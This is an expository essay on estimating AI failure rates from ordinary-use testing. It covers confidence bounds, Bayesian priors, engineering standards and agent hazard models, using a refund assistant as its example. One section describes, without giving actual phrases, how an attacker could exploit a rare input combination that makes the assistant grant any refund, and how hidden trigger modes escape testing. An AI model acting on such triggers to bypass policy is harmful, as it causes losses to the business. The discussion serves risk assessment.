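# Estimating accidental AI failure rates from ordinary use: the method and its assumptions

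## What a measured failure rate is meant to show

Statistical testing estimates how often a system will fail once people rely on it. Engineers run the system on a sample of the inputs it will meet in ordinary use, count the failures, and infer a future failure rate. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, define the method more strictly, requiring that test cases be generated at random with the same probabilities they would have in actual use. They wrote for suppliers of the European Space Agency, and British engineers have applied the method to the computers that shut down a nuclear reactor when its temperature or pressure leaves the safe range. The same inference now comes up for AI systems, as when a developer tries a language model on a few thousand typical requests, sees few or no errors, and concludes that errors will be rare after release.

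Other evidence about reliability is less direct than a measured failure rate. Strigini and Littlewood point out that careful development makes software reliable on average but cannot guarantee that a particular program has reached its target. Incident reports show that failures happen, but not how often. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that case without knowing how many conversations the chatbot handled.

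Suppose a retailer wants an AI assistant to decide refund requests. Before launch, staff run the assistant on 3,000 requests from the company's logs, check every decision, and find no wrongful refunds. After launch, the assistant will handle 10,000 requests a day, and the retailer wants to know how many wrongful refunds to expect.

If certain premises hold, a test with no failures gives an upper confidence bound, a value computed so that it lies at or above the true failure rate in a stated share of repeated test campaigns. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) works through a case of exactly 3,000 clean tests and gets a 95% bound just under one in a thousand. (The next section derives the formula.) At 10,000 requests a day, one in a thousand would mean ten wrongful refunds daily. The clean test is therefore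 evidence against rates much worse than that, but it leaves open anything from zero to ten a day.

### Demands, failures and the operational profile

A demand is one complete request on which the system can succeed or fail. What counts as complete depends on the system. For automated vehicles, *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) suggests that a demand could be a single trip. For the refund assistant, it is the whole exchange, from the customer's first message to the decision, together with the order record and policy text that the assistant consults. Counting each message as a demand would be a mistake, because the final decision is what is right or wrong, and it may depend on something the customer mentions only in the fourth message, such as that the parcel arrived a year ago. Strigini and Littlewood similarly treat a buyer's choice at a vending machine and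 the coins that follow as a single test case.

A failure is an output or action that breaks the stated specification. Here, the specification is that the assistant must not grant a refund that the retailer's written policy forbids. This specification is deliberately narrow, and an assistant that refused every request would meet it. A retailer who also worries about wrongful refusals has to add them to the specification and count them, since 3,000 decisions without a forbidden refund are no evidence about how often the assistant refuses refunds it should grant.

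The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands that a system receives in use. Machine-learning papers often call it the natural or deployment distribution. For the retailer, it covers the shares of damaged goods, late parcels and changed minds, and in principle every detail of how customers phrase their messages. The profile depends on the users as much as on the product. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of operating systems, whose profiles differ so much between users that the same software can seem dependable to one and unreliable to another.

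With these terms in place, the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn from actual use. Write p(x) for the probability that the next demand is x, and f(x) for the probability that the system fails when it receives x. Then

probability of failure on demand = Σ p(x) · f(x),

where the sum runs over all possible demands.

### Where the chance comes from

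This definition can apply even to conventional software. An ordinary program gives the same answer to the same input every time, so f(x) is either 0 or 1, but the process that presents inputs to it may well be random. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* makes this argument, which is the usual reply to the objection that probability doesn't apply to such programs. *IEC 61508*, the international standard on the safety of electronic control systems, has prompted much debate on this point.

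Suppose the assistant wrongly grants every refund request in which the customer paid partly by gift card, and such requests make up 4 in 10,000. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.0004, or four wrongful refunds on an average day. The randomness comes from which customers write in, not from the assistant. If a second retailer installs the identical assistant and 400 in 10,000 of its refund requests involve partial payment by gift card, the probability of failure there is 0.04.

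Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, models this as drawing balls from an urn. Each ball carries the number of an input and has a fixed colour, white if the program handles that input correctly and black if it fails. A common input appears on many balls and a rare one on few. Someone draws a ball, notes the colour, puts the ball back and stirs. The share of black balls is the probability of failure on demand. Ladkin built the model partly to answer a reliability expert who had claimed that the standard's tables hold only when all inputs are equally likely. The tables don't need that condition, because the inference depends only on the proportion of black balls. Some inputs can be far more common than others, provided that the test and later use draw from the same urn.

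The tester also does not know where the black balls are. Strigini and Littlewood list both uncertainties: which inputs will arrive, and which of the untried inputs would cause a failure. A retailer who knew about the gift-card fault would repair it, but one unaware of it has about a 30% chance of seeing 3,000 results without a failure (0.9996 to the power of 3,000).

Language models add another source of chance. A language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and most products pick a fragment at random according to those probabilities. The same refund request may therefore succeed one day and fail the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat this randomness as inherent in agents, which are systems where a language model carries out tasks by taking actions. The definition above still applies, but f(x) can now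 take any value between 0 and 1. Ladkin also allows for this case, since a program with one nondeterministic step has a distribution of outputs for each input. Strigini and Littlewood would reach the same result by defining the input to include everything that affects the output, which for a language model includes the random draws.

Two assistants with the same sum can differ in ways that matter in practice. An erratic assistant that has trouble with 2% of requests, and wrongly grants those in one run out of fifty, has the same probability of failure as the gift-card assistant, 0.0004. A customer refused by the gift-card assistant gains nothing by sending the request again, but a customer whose request is among the erratic assistant's 2% has about a 64% chance of getting the money at least once in fifty tries. Rabanser and colleagues point out more generally that an average score doesn't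 distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish them, and one measure based on such runs is pass^k, the probability that k separate runs all succeed.

### The argument and its premises

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, report that assessors often meet developers who want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and get a reliability level. Ladkin and Littlewood say this generally fails because the developers have not shown that the conditions required for the calculation hold. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, list the conditions that *IEC 61508* sets for such tests. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the chance of failure must stay constant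 over time.

1. The 3,000 logged requests are representative: each kind of request turns up in the test as often, proportionally, as it will in use. If this is false, the retailer has measured the failure rate for somebody else's customers.
2. The assistant and its use are stationary, so the probability of failure stays the same from the test onwards. Otherwise the result describes a system that no longer exists, or a stream of requests that has since moved on.
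3. The trials are independent: given the true failure rate, the outcome of one request does not change the probability of failure on another. Five hundred near-copies of a single complaint would break this premise, and the retailer would have much less evidence than the number 3,000 suggests.
4. Staff notice every failure. If they overlook wrongful refunds, zero failures means only zero that anyone spotted.
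5. The statistics are valid, which covers both the formula and the counting. A team that hits a failure at request 1,200, repairs the assistant and carries on to 3,000 has not run 3,000 clean tests of the repaired assistant, and its bound comes out too low.

Therefore, with 95% confidence, the assistant will wrongly grant fewer than about one request in a thousand.

More testing does not make up for a false assumption. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* explains that if the assumptions are correct, the only doubt left concerns the amount of evidence. Further failure-free tests reduce that doubt, but not doubts about the assumptions. Three million requests from an unrepresentative log would give a very tight bound on the wrong quantity. The error can also be large. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example with 3,000 failure-free tests, only six tests came from one class of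 demand. When they supposed that this class would make up about 10% of real use instead of 0.2%, the bound rose from 0.001 to 0.04.

The premises are much more plausible for some systems than for others. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, engineers tested the reactor's protection system on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in a thousand at 99% confidence. Conditions there were close to ideal. Engineers can list the events that require a shutdown, the system returns to the same initial state after each one, and a failure is easy to recognise because every simulated event should end in a shutdown. The refund assistant has none of these advantages. Its customers can write anything, and somebody has to read the policy to judge each decision. Its supplier may replace the underlying model at any time, and Pan and colleagues hold that a change of model, prompt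 or tool can invalidate earlier evidence and requires retesting whatever the change affects. Independence is also doubtful if the assistant remembers past conversations. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assumes independent trials only where each task starts in a fresh session without memory.

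### Accidents and attacks

The measured rate covers only random accidents, meaning failures on inputs that nobody chose in order to cause a failure. Suppose that one request in a million contains a combination of phrases that makes the assistant grant any refund. Ordinary customers will use it by chance about once in a hundred days, and a test of 3,000 requests has a 0.3% chance of including it. A fraudster who finds the combination can use it every time. If he sends 200 such requests in a day, the retailer pays 200 wrongful refunds, although the probability of failure under the ordinary profile is still one in a million. In terms of the sum above, the fraudster has left f(x) unchanged but replaced p(x) with a distribution that puts all its weight where f(x) is 1.

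A failure rate measured in ordinary use bounds how often the system fails by accident, but not how often it fails when someone is trying to make it fail.

A long clean record doesn't help much here either, because ordinary use leaves rare faults undiscovered. Strigini and Littlewood cite a study of field data by Adams, who found that about 30% of the faults in the systems he examined would each show up less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Such faults hardly matter to honest users, but they may be as useful to an attacker as any other, and he need not search for them by typing ordinary requests and waiting. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that stops performing its critical function when a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. The operating history contains no example of that combination, so the record looks excellent, but a malicious insider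 who knows the combination could keep the function disabled almost continually.

The line between accidental failures and attacks is not always sharp. If a customer happens on phrases that make a retailer's assistant fail and posts them on a forum, the people who copy them are choosing an input because it causes a failure, even if none of them think of themselves as attackers. Researchers also disagree about what reliability covers. Rabanser and colleagues limit it to natural variation and incidental faults, excluding adversarial attacks. Pan and colleagues want a reliability claim to state which adversarial conditions it covers. A retailer could use the wider definition, but it would need evidence for the adversarial part from people who set out to break the assistant.

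### Reliability beside accuracy, safety and security

Security deals with resistance to deliberate attack and normally starts from an explicit model of who the attacker is and what they can do. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues separate reliability from security for this reason, and from accuracy and safety for other reasons.

In machine learning, accuracy is the proportion of correct answers on a fixed set of data. The refund assistant may score 100% on its 3,000 requests, but that score describes only those requests. Reliability concerns future demands, so an estimate of it needs an operational profile and a statement of uncertainty, neither of which is part of an accuracy score. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to include consistency between runs, robustness to small changes and the ability to predict one's own errors. Reliability in this sense also differs from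 accuracy. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

Safety concerns how bad the failures are. A system that fails often but harmlessly is unreliable but safe, while one that fails very rarely is still unsafe if the results are disastrous. A plain count of failures counts a wrongful refund of $5 the same as one of $50,000. Strigini and Littlewood offer two remedies. The retailer can set a separate limit for each class of failure, with a far stricter one for large sums, or assign a cost to every failure and estimate the probability that the monthly total stays below a given amount.

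## How many tests support a claimed failure rate

If all five premises hold for the refund assistant, and staff have found no wrongful refund in 3,000 decisions, we can use arithmetic alone to work out what this implies about its failure rate.

Write p for the unknown probability of failure on demand. A single request succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 0.01, a clean run of 3,000 would turn up about once in twelve trillion test campaigns, so the retailer can dismiss that rate. If p were 0.0005, a clean run would turn up in 22% of campaigns, which is far too often to dismiss anything. The usual convention draws the line at 5%:

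(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 3,000 this gives 0.000998, the 95% upper confidence bound that was consistent with ten wrongful refunds a day. For small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) reports that doctors use them for complications that have not yet occurred. The textbook margin of error is useless when there are no failures, because it comes out as zero plus or minus zero.

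The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 0.001 or worse, at most 5% of test campaigns would finish without a failure. It is not the probability that this assistant's failure rate is better than 0.001. Calculating that probability also requires specifying how plausible the various rates were before the test.

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires far fewer extra tests than lowering the claimed failure rate tenfold. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6. Bishop and Povyakalo accordingly put the requirement for a rate of one in a thousand at 4,600 clean tests, about 50% more than for 95% confidence. The 5,000 tests at Sizewell B exceeded that requirement. A failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many tests. At 95% confidence, a rate of one in ten thousand requires 30,000 clean requests, and one in a million requires 3 million.

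An assistant can fail the test even if its true failure rate is lower than the claimed one. If its true rate is 0.0005, half of what the retailer wants to show, it has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 requests without a failure. At 0.0001, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs an assistant with a failure rate about a tenth of the claimed one.

A series of tests without a failure is weak evidence for one low failure rate over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a safety benchmark of 520 prompts, for which a result with no failures bounds the failure rate at 0.57%. If someone initially thought rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 were equally likely, they would still give the higher rate a probability of about 43% after seeing that result. If the two rates were 0.01 and 0.005, the probability of the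 higher one would fall to about 7%. The prompts in such a benchmark are chosen to provoke harm, so it doesn't measure the rate of accidental failures, but the same formula applies to them.

### When the test finds a failure

Suppose that staff find one wrongful refund among the 3,000. The bound is now the value of p at which a result this good, meaning no failures or one, has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n + n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05.

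The solution is about 4.74/n, or 0.0016, which would mean up to sixteen wrongful refunds a day. The most likely rate is much lower, at one in 3,000. To bring the bound back to 0.001, the retailer would have needed about 4,740 requests with no second failure.

The 5% error rate holds only if the retailer fixes the size of the test in advance. It no longer holds if the retailer responds to a failure by running another 1,740 requests and then claiming the original bound. An assistant whose true failure rate is exactly 0.001 has a 5% chance of no failures in the first 2,995 requests, and a further 2.6% chance of failing once in those requests and then not failing in the extra 1,740. A retailer who allows the extension will therefore wrongly accept such an assistant almost 8% of the time.

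Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive a bound that stays valid even if testers check it after every trial and stop whenever they like. It applies to a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen. That suits a developer who fixes each kind of failure as it appears and worries mainly about those still undiscovered. In data from real sessions with coding agents, the bound was lower than an older one that is valid only for a test of fixed size.

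### The chance that future use will be clean

A retailer about to launch may care less about p than about the chance of getting through the first day without a wrongful refund. Bayesian inference can give this probability by starting with a prior distribution over the possible values of p and updating it with the test results.

The simplest prior is uniform, which makes every value of p between 0 and 1 equally plausible. After n clean trials, the updated density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Averaging (1 − p)^m over that density gives

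chance that the next m trials are all clean = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), so the chance of repeating a clean record is almost exactly one half, however long the record is. After 3,000 clean requests, the chance of no failures in the first day's 10,000 requests is 3,001/13,001, or 0.23. The chance has already fallen to 95% after 158 requests, about 23 minutes of trade.

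These figures depend heavily on the prior. The uniform prior is odd because, before any testing, it gives only a one in a thousand chance that the assistant's failure rate is below 0.001. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near zero (and near one). With it, the same 3,000 failure-free trials give a 95% bound of 0.00064 instead of 0.001, and the chance of a first day without failures rises from 0.23 to 0.48. Both priors are treated as neutral, but *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) warns that conclusions from few or no failures are seriously sensitive to such choices.

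### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few people can defend a complete prior, so Zhao and colleagues propose asking the assessor for a single statement they might be able to defend, such as being 90% sure that the assistant's failure rate is at most 0.0001. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim and uses that confidence as the result.

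Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is no worse than 0.001, and the assessor is 90% confident that it is no worse than 0.0001. The prior least favourable to the claim, given that confidence, puts probability 0.9 at exactly 0.0001 and 0.1 just above 0.001. If any of the 0.9 were at a lower rate, tests without failures would support the claim more strongly. The 0.1 is just above 0.001 because at any lower rate it would count towards the claim, and at a higher rate tests without failures would reduce it more.

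After 1,000 clean trials, the two possibilities have these weights:

- rate 0.0001: 0.9 × 0.9999^1000 = 0.814
- rate just above 0.001: 0.1 × 0.999^1000 = 0.037

The confidence in the claim is 0.814/(0.814 + 0.037), or about 96%. To reach 95%, the assessor needs 830 failure-free trials, compared with 2,995 under the rule of three. This reduction comes entirely from the prior belief, and a weaker belief can require more trials than the rule of three does.

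| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.0001 | Confidence in 0.001 after 1,000 clean trials | After 3,000 | Clean trials needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 830 |
| 50% | 71% | 94% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 21% | 62% | 5,710 |

If the assessor claims 90% confidence before testing but the evidence at that point justifies only 50%, the 96% reported after testing should have been 71%. The clean record would do little to reveal the mistake, since an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.001 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 requests without a failure.

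The 90% could come from the record of similar systems. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest starting with those that passed similar checks and finding what fraction turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. They would lower that fraction somewhat to be cautious about the data, and raise it if the new system ran in simulation without failing. They think such confidence is most plausible for a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops a vehicle, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. The retailer's equivalent might be a short program that blocks any refund on an order more than 30 days old.

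The historical route requires many requests when applied to the assistant itself. If 29 earlier assistants had all met the target, the retailer could say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such assistants do, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. But showing that each of the 29 had a failure rate below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 requests without a failure, or some 870,000 in total. Assistants already in service could supply that many if somebody checked their decisions, but the evidence would apply only if the new assistant resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that engineers have not kept this kind of record even for conventional software. For instance, nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property of a program turns out to be false.

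Even a well-founded 90% belief that the failure rate is at most 0.0001 limits what testing can show. The belief doesn't specify how likely the lower rates are, so the critic can always put the whole 0.9 at 0.0001, and then no amount of testing will give any confidence that the rate is at most 0.00009. After three million requests without a failure, the conservative confidence would still be zero, although the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in a million. At that point the assessor should either use the rule-of-three bound or find a further belief to defend.

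The least favourable prior also changes with the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for the probability that the next m demands are all clean. For an assessor with the same 90% belief and 3,000 clean trials, their formula gives at least a 0.35 chance of a clean first day. The least favourable prior now places the remaining 10% of belief at a failure rate of about 0.00025. Placing it at 0.001 would lower the chance less, because 3,000 clean trials already make that rate unlikely. An assessor who reused the prior from the earlier problem would get 0.37, which is slightly too high. The difference is small here, but Zhao, Salako and colleagues show that naive attempts at caution can produce over-optimistic claims.

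### The limit on very high reliability

Some equipment on civil aircraft has to fail less than once in a billion hours. For a system that runs continuously, engineers use a failure rate, λ, which is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. The chance of running T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), and setting this to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ. Supporting a claimed rate of one failure in a billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than three centuries.

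Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation for a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. They then examined ways engineers might hope to avoid such a test.

Researchers hoped to predict failure rates with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers find and remove bugs. In the data that Butler and Finelli used, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running. The best of the six programs in the data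 would need 45,000 years of running.

Redundancy may support a much lower claimed failure rate, but the assumption that the programs fail independently needs its own evidence. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails once in a million executions, independence would imply that two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could watch them for a hundred years, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude that the programs were independent. They would then overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

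Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If an input arrives once a day in service but takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. They thought this exception was irrelevant to flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. It is more relevant to a refund assistant, since the retailer can run many copies at once and doesn't have to wait for customers. But Butler and Finelli point out that somebody must also determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

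### Combining tests with other evidence

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had come to much the same view in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They examined testing, growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice, and concluded that even all four combined would often fall several orders of magnitude short of what real applications required.

Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't close a gap of that size. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an aircraft system fails at most once in 10 billion hours, and wants 95% confidence that it fails at most once in a billion hours. By the same calculation as before, the assessor still needs 830 million hours without a failure. The prior belief reduces the testing by almost three quarters, but what remains would take one system about 95,000 years. Zhao, Salako and colleagues accept that some targets will stay too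 high to verify in practice.

Testing the parts of a redundant system separately lowers the bound on its failure rate less than one might expect. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a bound that does not assume the parts fail independently. If the system fails only when two components fail together, the assessor may add up their clean tests. For example, if two assistants must both approve a refund and each has 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.0005. Multiplying their separate bounds, as if the failures were independent, would give 0.000001.

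A more powerful argument pairs a complex system with one simple enough to be perfect. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that with such a design an assessor needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose that every refund the assistant approves must also pass a small checking program, which either enforces the whole policy correctly or contains a fault. A wrongful refund then requires the assistant to fail and the checker to be faulty. Whether the checker has a fault does not vary from one request to the next, so it cannot coincide with the requests that the assistant finds hard. The probabilities therefore multiply:

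chance of a wrongful refund ≤ chance that the assistant fails × chance that the checker is faulty.

Multiplying 0.001 for the assistant by a 1% doubt about the checker gives one in 100,000, or about one wrongful refund every ten days. The retailer would have needed 300,000 clean requests to show a rate that low by testing alone.

This argument also uses careful development correctly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that good practice aims to remove all faults, so it is evidence for the probability of perfection, not for any particular failure rate. The weak points are the 1% figure and the assumption that the assessor's doubts about the two parts are unrelated. Those doubts are related if the same person misread the policy when writing both the assistant's instructions and the checker. A policy with phrases like "reasonable wear" may also be impossible to express as a small program.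 And to get from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the retailer would have to be 99.9999% sure of the checker, which seems out of reach for anything but a trivial program.

Littlewood and Strigini say that some practitioners, including ones they respect, think it infeasible to put probabilities on design faults and believe that demanding them invites self-delusion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes avionics guidance that offers no method for predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini reply that these practitioners still have to argue that their preferred practices make accidents rarer, which is itself a claim about probability. They also consider it a benefit if the calculation shows little ground for confidence before deployment.

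That seems right to me as far as it goes, but it leaves the developer with a choice.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest deploying with limited confidence, not deploying, or setting a weaker requirement for the early years and openly defending it as an acceptable risk. Strigini (2025) adds that writing out the probabilistic argument can show that a claim is outlandish but also lead to a similar claim that could be proved, usually one that is more modest and needs new evidence.

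How low a failure rate testing can support depends on the system. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed limit, though later authors often credit them with one of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They meant that readers could work out how much testing a claim needs and judge whether it was feasible. If checking a refund decision takes a minute, a retailer's staff would need 500 hours to check the 30,000 failure-free decisions that support a claim of one failure in 10,000. A claim of one in a million would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of work for one person.

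## Failure rates per query, per hour and per deployment

If the refund assistant wrongly grants one request in 10,000 and handles 10,000 requests a day, it makes about one wrongful refund a day, or 0.04 an hour and 365 a year. These figures suit different decisions. The retailer can use the rate per request to compare the assistant with a rival product or with its own clerks. It can use the hourly rate to decide how often to check the log, since a fault can do damage until somebody looks. It can use the yearly total to decide how much money to set aside, or whether to launch at all.

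Two other units matter when people use a system repeatedly. A rate per task or conversation is appropriate if a single mistake spoils the whole exchange. If each of eight messages has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of a spoiled conversation is up to 0.8%. A rate per user describes one person's risk over a month or a year. Pan and colleagues add that exposure for AI systems may also be measured in miles, task-hours or tool calls (the requests an agent sends to other software), and that operators rarely record it.

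### Converting one rate into another

Three formulas cover most conversions. For N demands, each with probability of failure p,

expected number of failures = N · p

failure rate per hour = demands per hour · p

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Failure rates per query and per hour need only averages. One failure in a million queries, at a billion queries a day, means 1,000 expected failures a day, whether they are spread evenly or all happen in one afternoon. But the average has to be over queries, not hours. Suppose the assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each query during a busy hour with 900 queries, and never fails during a quiet hour with 100. Its average probability of failure per query is 0.0009. Averaging the two hourly figures would give 0.0005, which is too low.

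The third formula assumes that failures are independent. If they were, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean a 63% chance that the retailer makes at least one wrongful refund on any given day. If failures instead came a hundred at a time, on one day in a hundred, the chance would be 1%, although the average would still be one failure a day. Without assuming independence, the retailer can say only that the chance is at most N · p.

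People often use the expected number of harmful outputs, N · p, as the chance of at least one, which works only when N · p is small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and equate the chance of at least one harmful output with the expected number, 1. The expected number is right, but if the queries are independent, 37% of days would pass without any harmful output.

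The risk per user depends on how failures are distributed among users as well as on how many there are. If a chatbot has 100 million users who each send ten queries a day, and one query in a million fails, the expected total is 365,000 failures a year. If every user runs the same risk, about 364,000 people have a failure, nearly all of them only once. If the failures all fall on the one user in a thousand whose work happens to trigger them, about 97,000 people are affected, with nearly four failures each on average. The failure rate per query is the same in both cases, but the people affected in the second case have a much stronger reason to stop using the product.

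For a failure that must not happen even once, the relevant figure is again the chance that it never occurs in future use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability this way and criticise earlier statistical work on language models for estimating only the failure probability. At a billion queries a day, keeping the chance of any failure in a year below 1% requires a failure probability under three in a hundred trillion per query. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300 times as many failure-free tests as there are queries in the year. The multiple is the same for a deployment of any size, including the retailer's.

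### Units in engineering standards

*IEC 61508* sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. It sets separate numerical bands for functions that act on demand and functions in frequent or continuous use, counting only dangerous failures. A function is "low demand" if it is needed no more than once a year, such as one that shuts down a plant in an emergency.

| Safety integrity level | Low demand: chance of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
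|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

The columns roughly agree for a system that receives one demand a year, because a year has 8,760 hours, or nearly 10,000. If such a system has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand, it fails on average about once every 88 million hours.

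At higher rates of use the two columns come apart, and anyone who reads the wrong one will be badly misled. Suppose that wrongful refunds were a safety matter and that the assistant's failure probability was 1 in 1,000. In the low-demand column that looks respectable, on the border between levels 2 and 3. But the assistant handles about 417 requests an hour, so the per-hour column applies, and there its rate is 0.4 failures an hour. That is some 40,000 times too high for even the weakest level. (The numbers are only part of what the standard asks for.)

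Civil aviation also uses an hourly rate. American and European certification guidance for airliners sets a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour for each failure condition that could destroy the aircraft. The limit applies to each condition separately, so it isn't the permitted accident rate for the whole aircraft. Butler and Finelli's target of one in a billion is ten times stricter because it covers a ten-hour flight instead of a single hour.

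Military buyers often care about the chance of failure during a mission. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the US Defense Department's operational test office, converts between hours and missions with the exponential formula already used for continuous operation, but states the failure rate as its inverse, the mean time between failures. A howitzer with a mean of 62.5 hours has a 25% chance of failing during an 18-hour mission. A bomb needs a mean of 199 hours for a 99% chance of completing a two-hour flight without failure. With that mean, about one in a hundred such flights will end in a failure, and lowering it to 39 hours would allow five. The guidance calls a 200-hour requirement unreasonable because no single bomb will ever fly for more than 50 hours, but this confuses a failure rate with a lifespan.

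### Long tasks and the constant-hazard model

The howitzer formula assumes a constant hazard, so the chance of failing in the next hour is the same however long the mission has lasted. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed the same model for AI agents on long tasks, using data from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on software tasks and tests agents on the same tasks. METR reports a time horizon for each agent, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a given probability.

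Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time will complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time, so its 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many steps, and that failing at any one of them fails the whole. The model also fixes the ratio between horizons:

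80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.322.

The result of such a calculation depends heavily on what counts as a step and which steps can fail. A common version counts each token, the fragment of text that a language model produces at each step, and concludes that a 1% error rate per token leaves only a 37% chance of getting 100 tokens right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that errors on the rest become rarer as text accumulates. The paper bases this argument on other people's results and fits no data of its own. If nine of the 100 tokens carried the 1% risk and the others almost none, the chance of success would be 91%.

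Ord's predicted ratio was close for the best agent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Across models, however, METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. A constant hazard rate would make them about three times shorter. The gap became much wider with Claude Opus 4.5. On its original task suite, METR put the 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon at 27 minutes, whereas a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. It also predicts a failure rate of 6% on 27-minute tasks, and the actual rate was about three times that, at 20%.

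One interpretation is that the hazard falls during a task, so an agent that gets through the early stages becomes less likely to fail. Ord came round to this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But differences between tasks can produce the same figures, as he had pointed out in a footnote to the earlier paper. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but at every task length 40% of tasks are hard, with a half-life of 29 minutes for the agent, and 60% are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours. The agent would then complete 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, the same figures METR found for Claude Opus 4.5.

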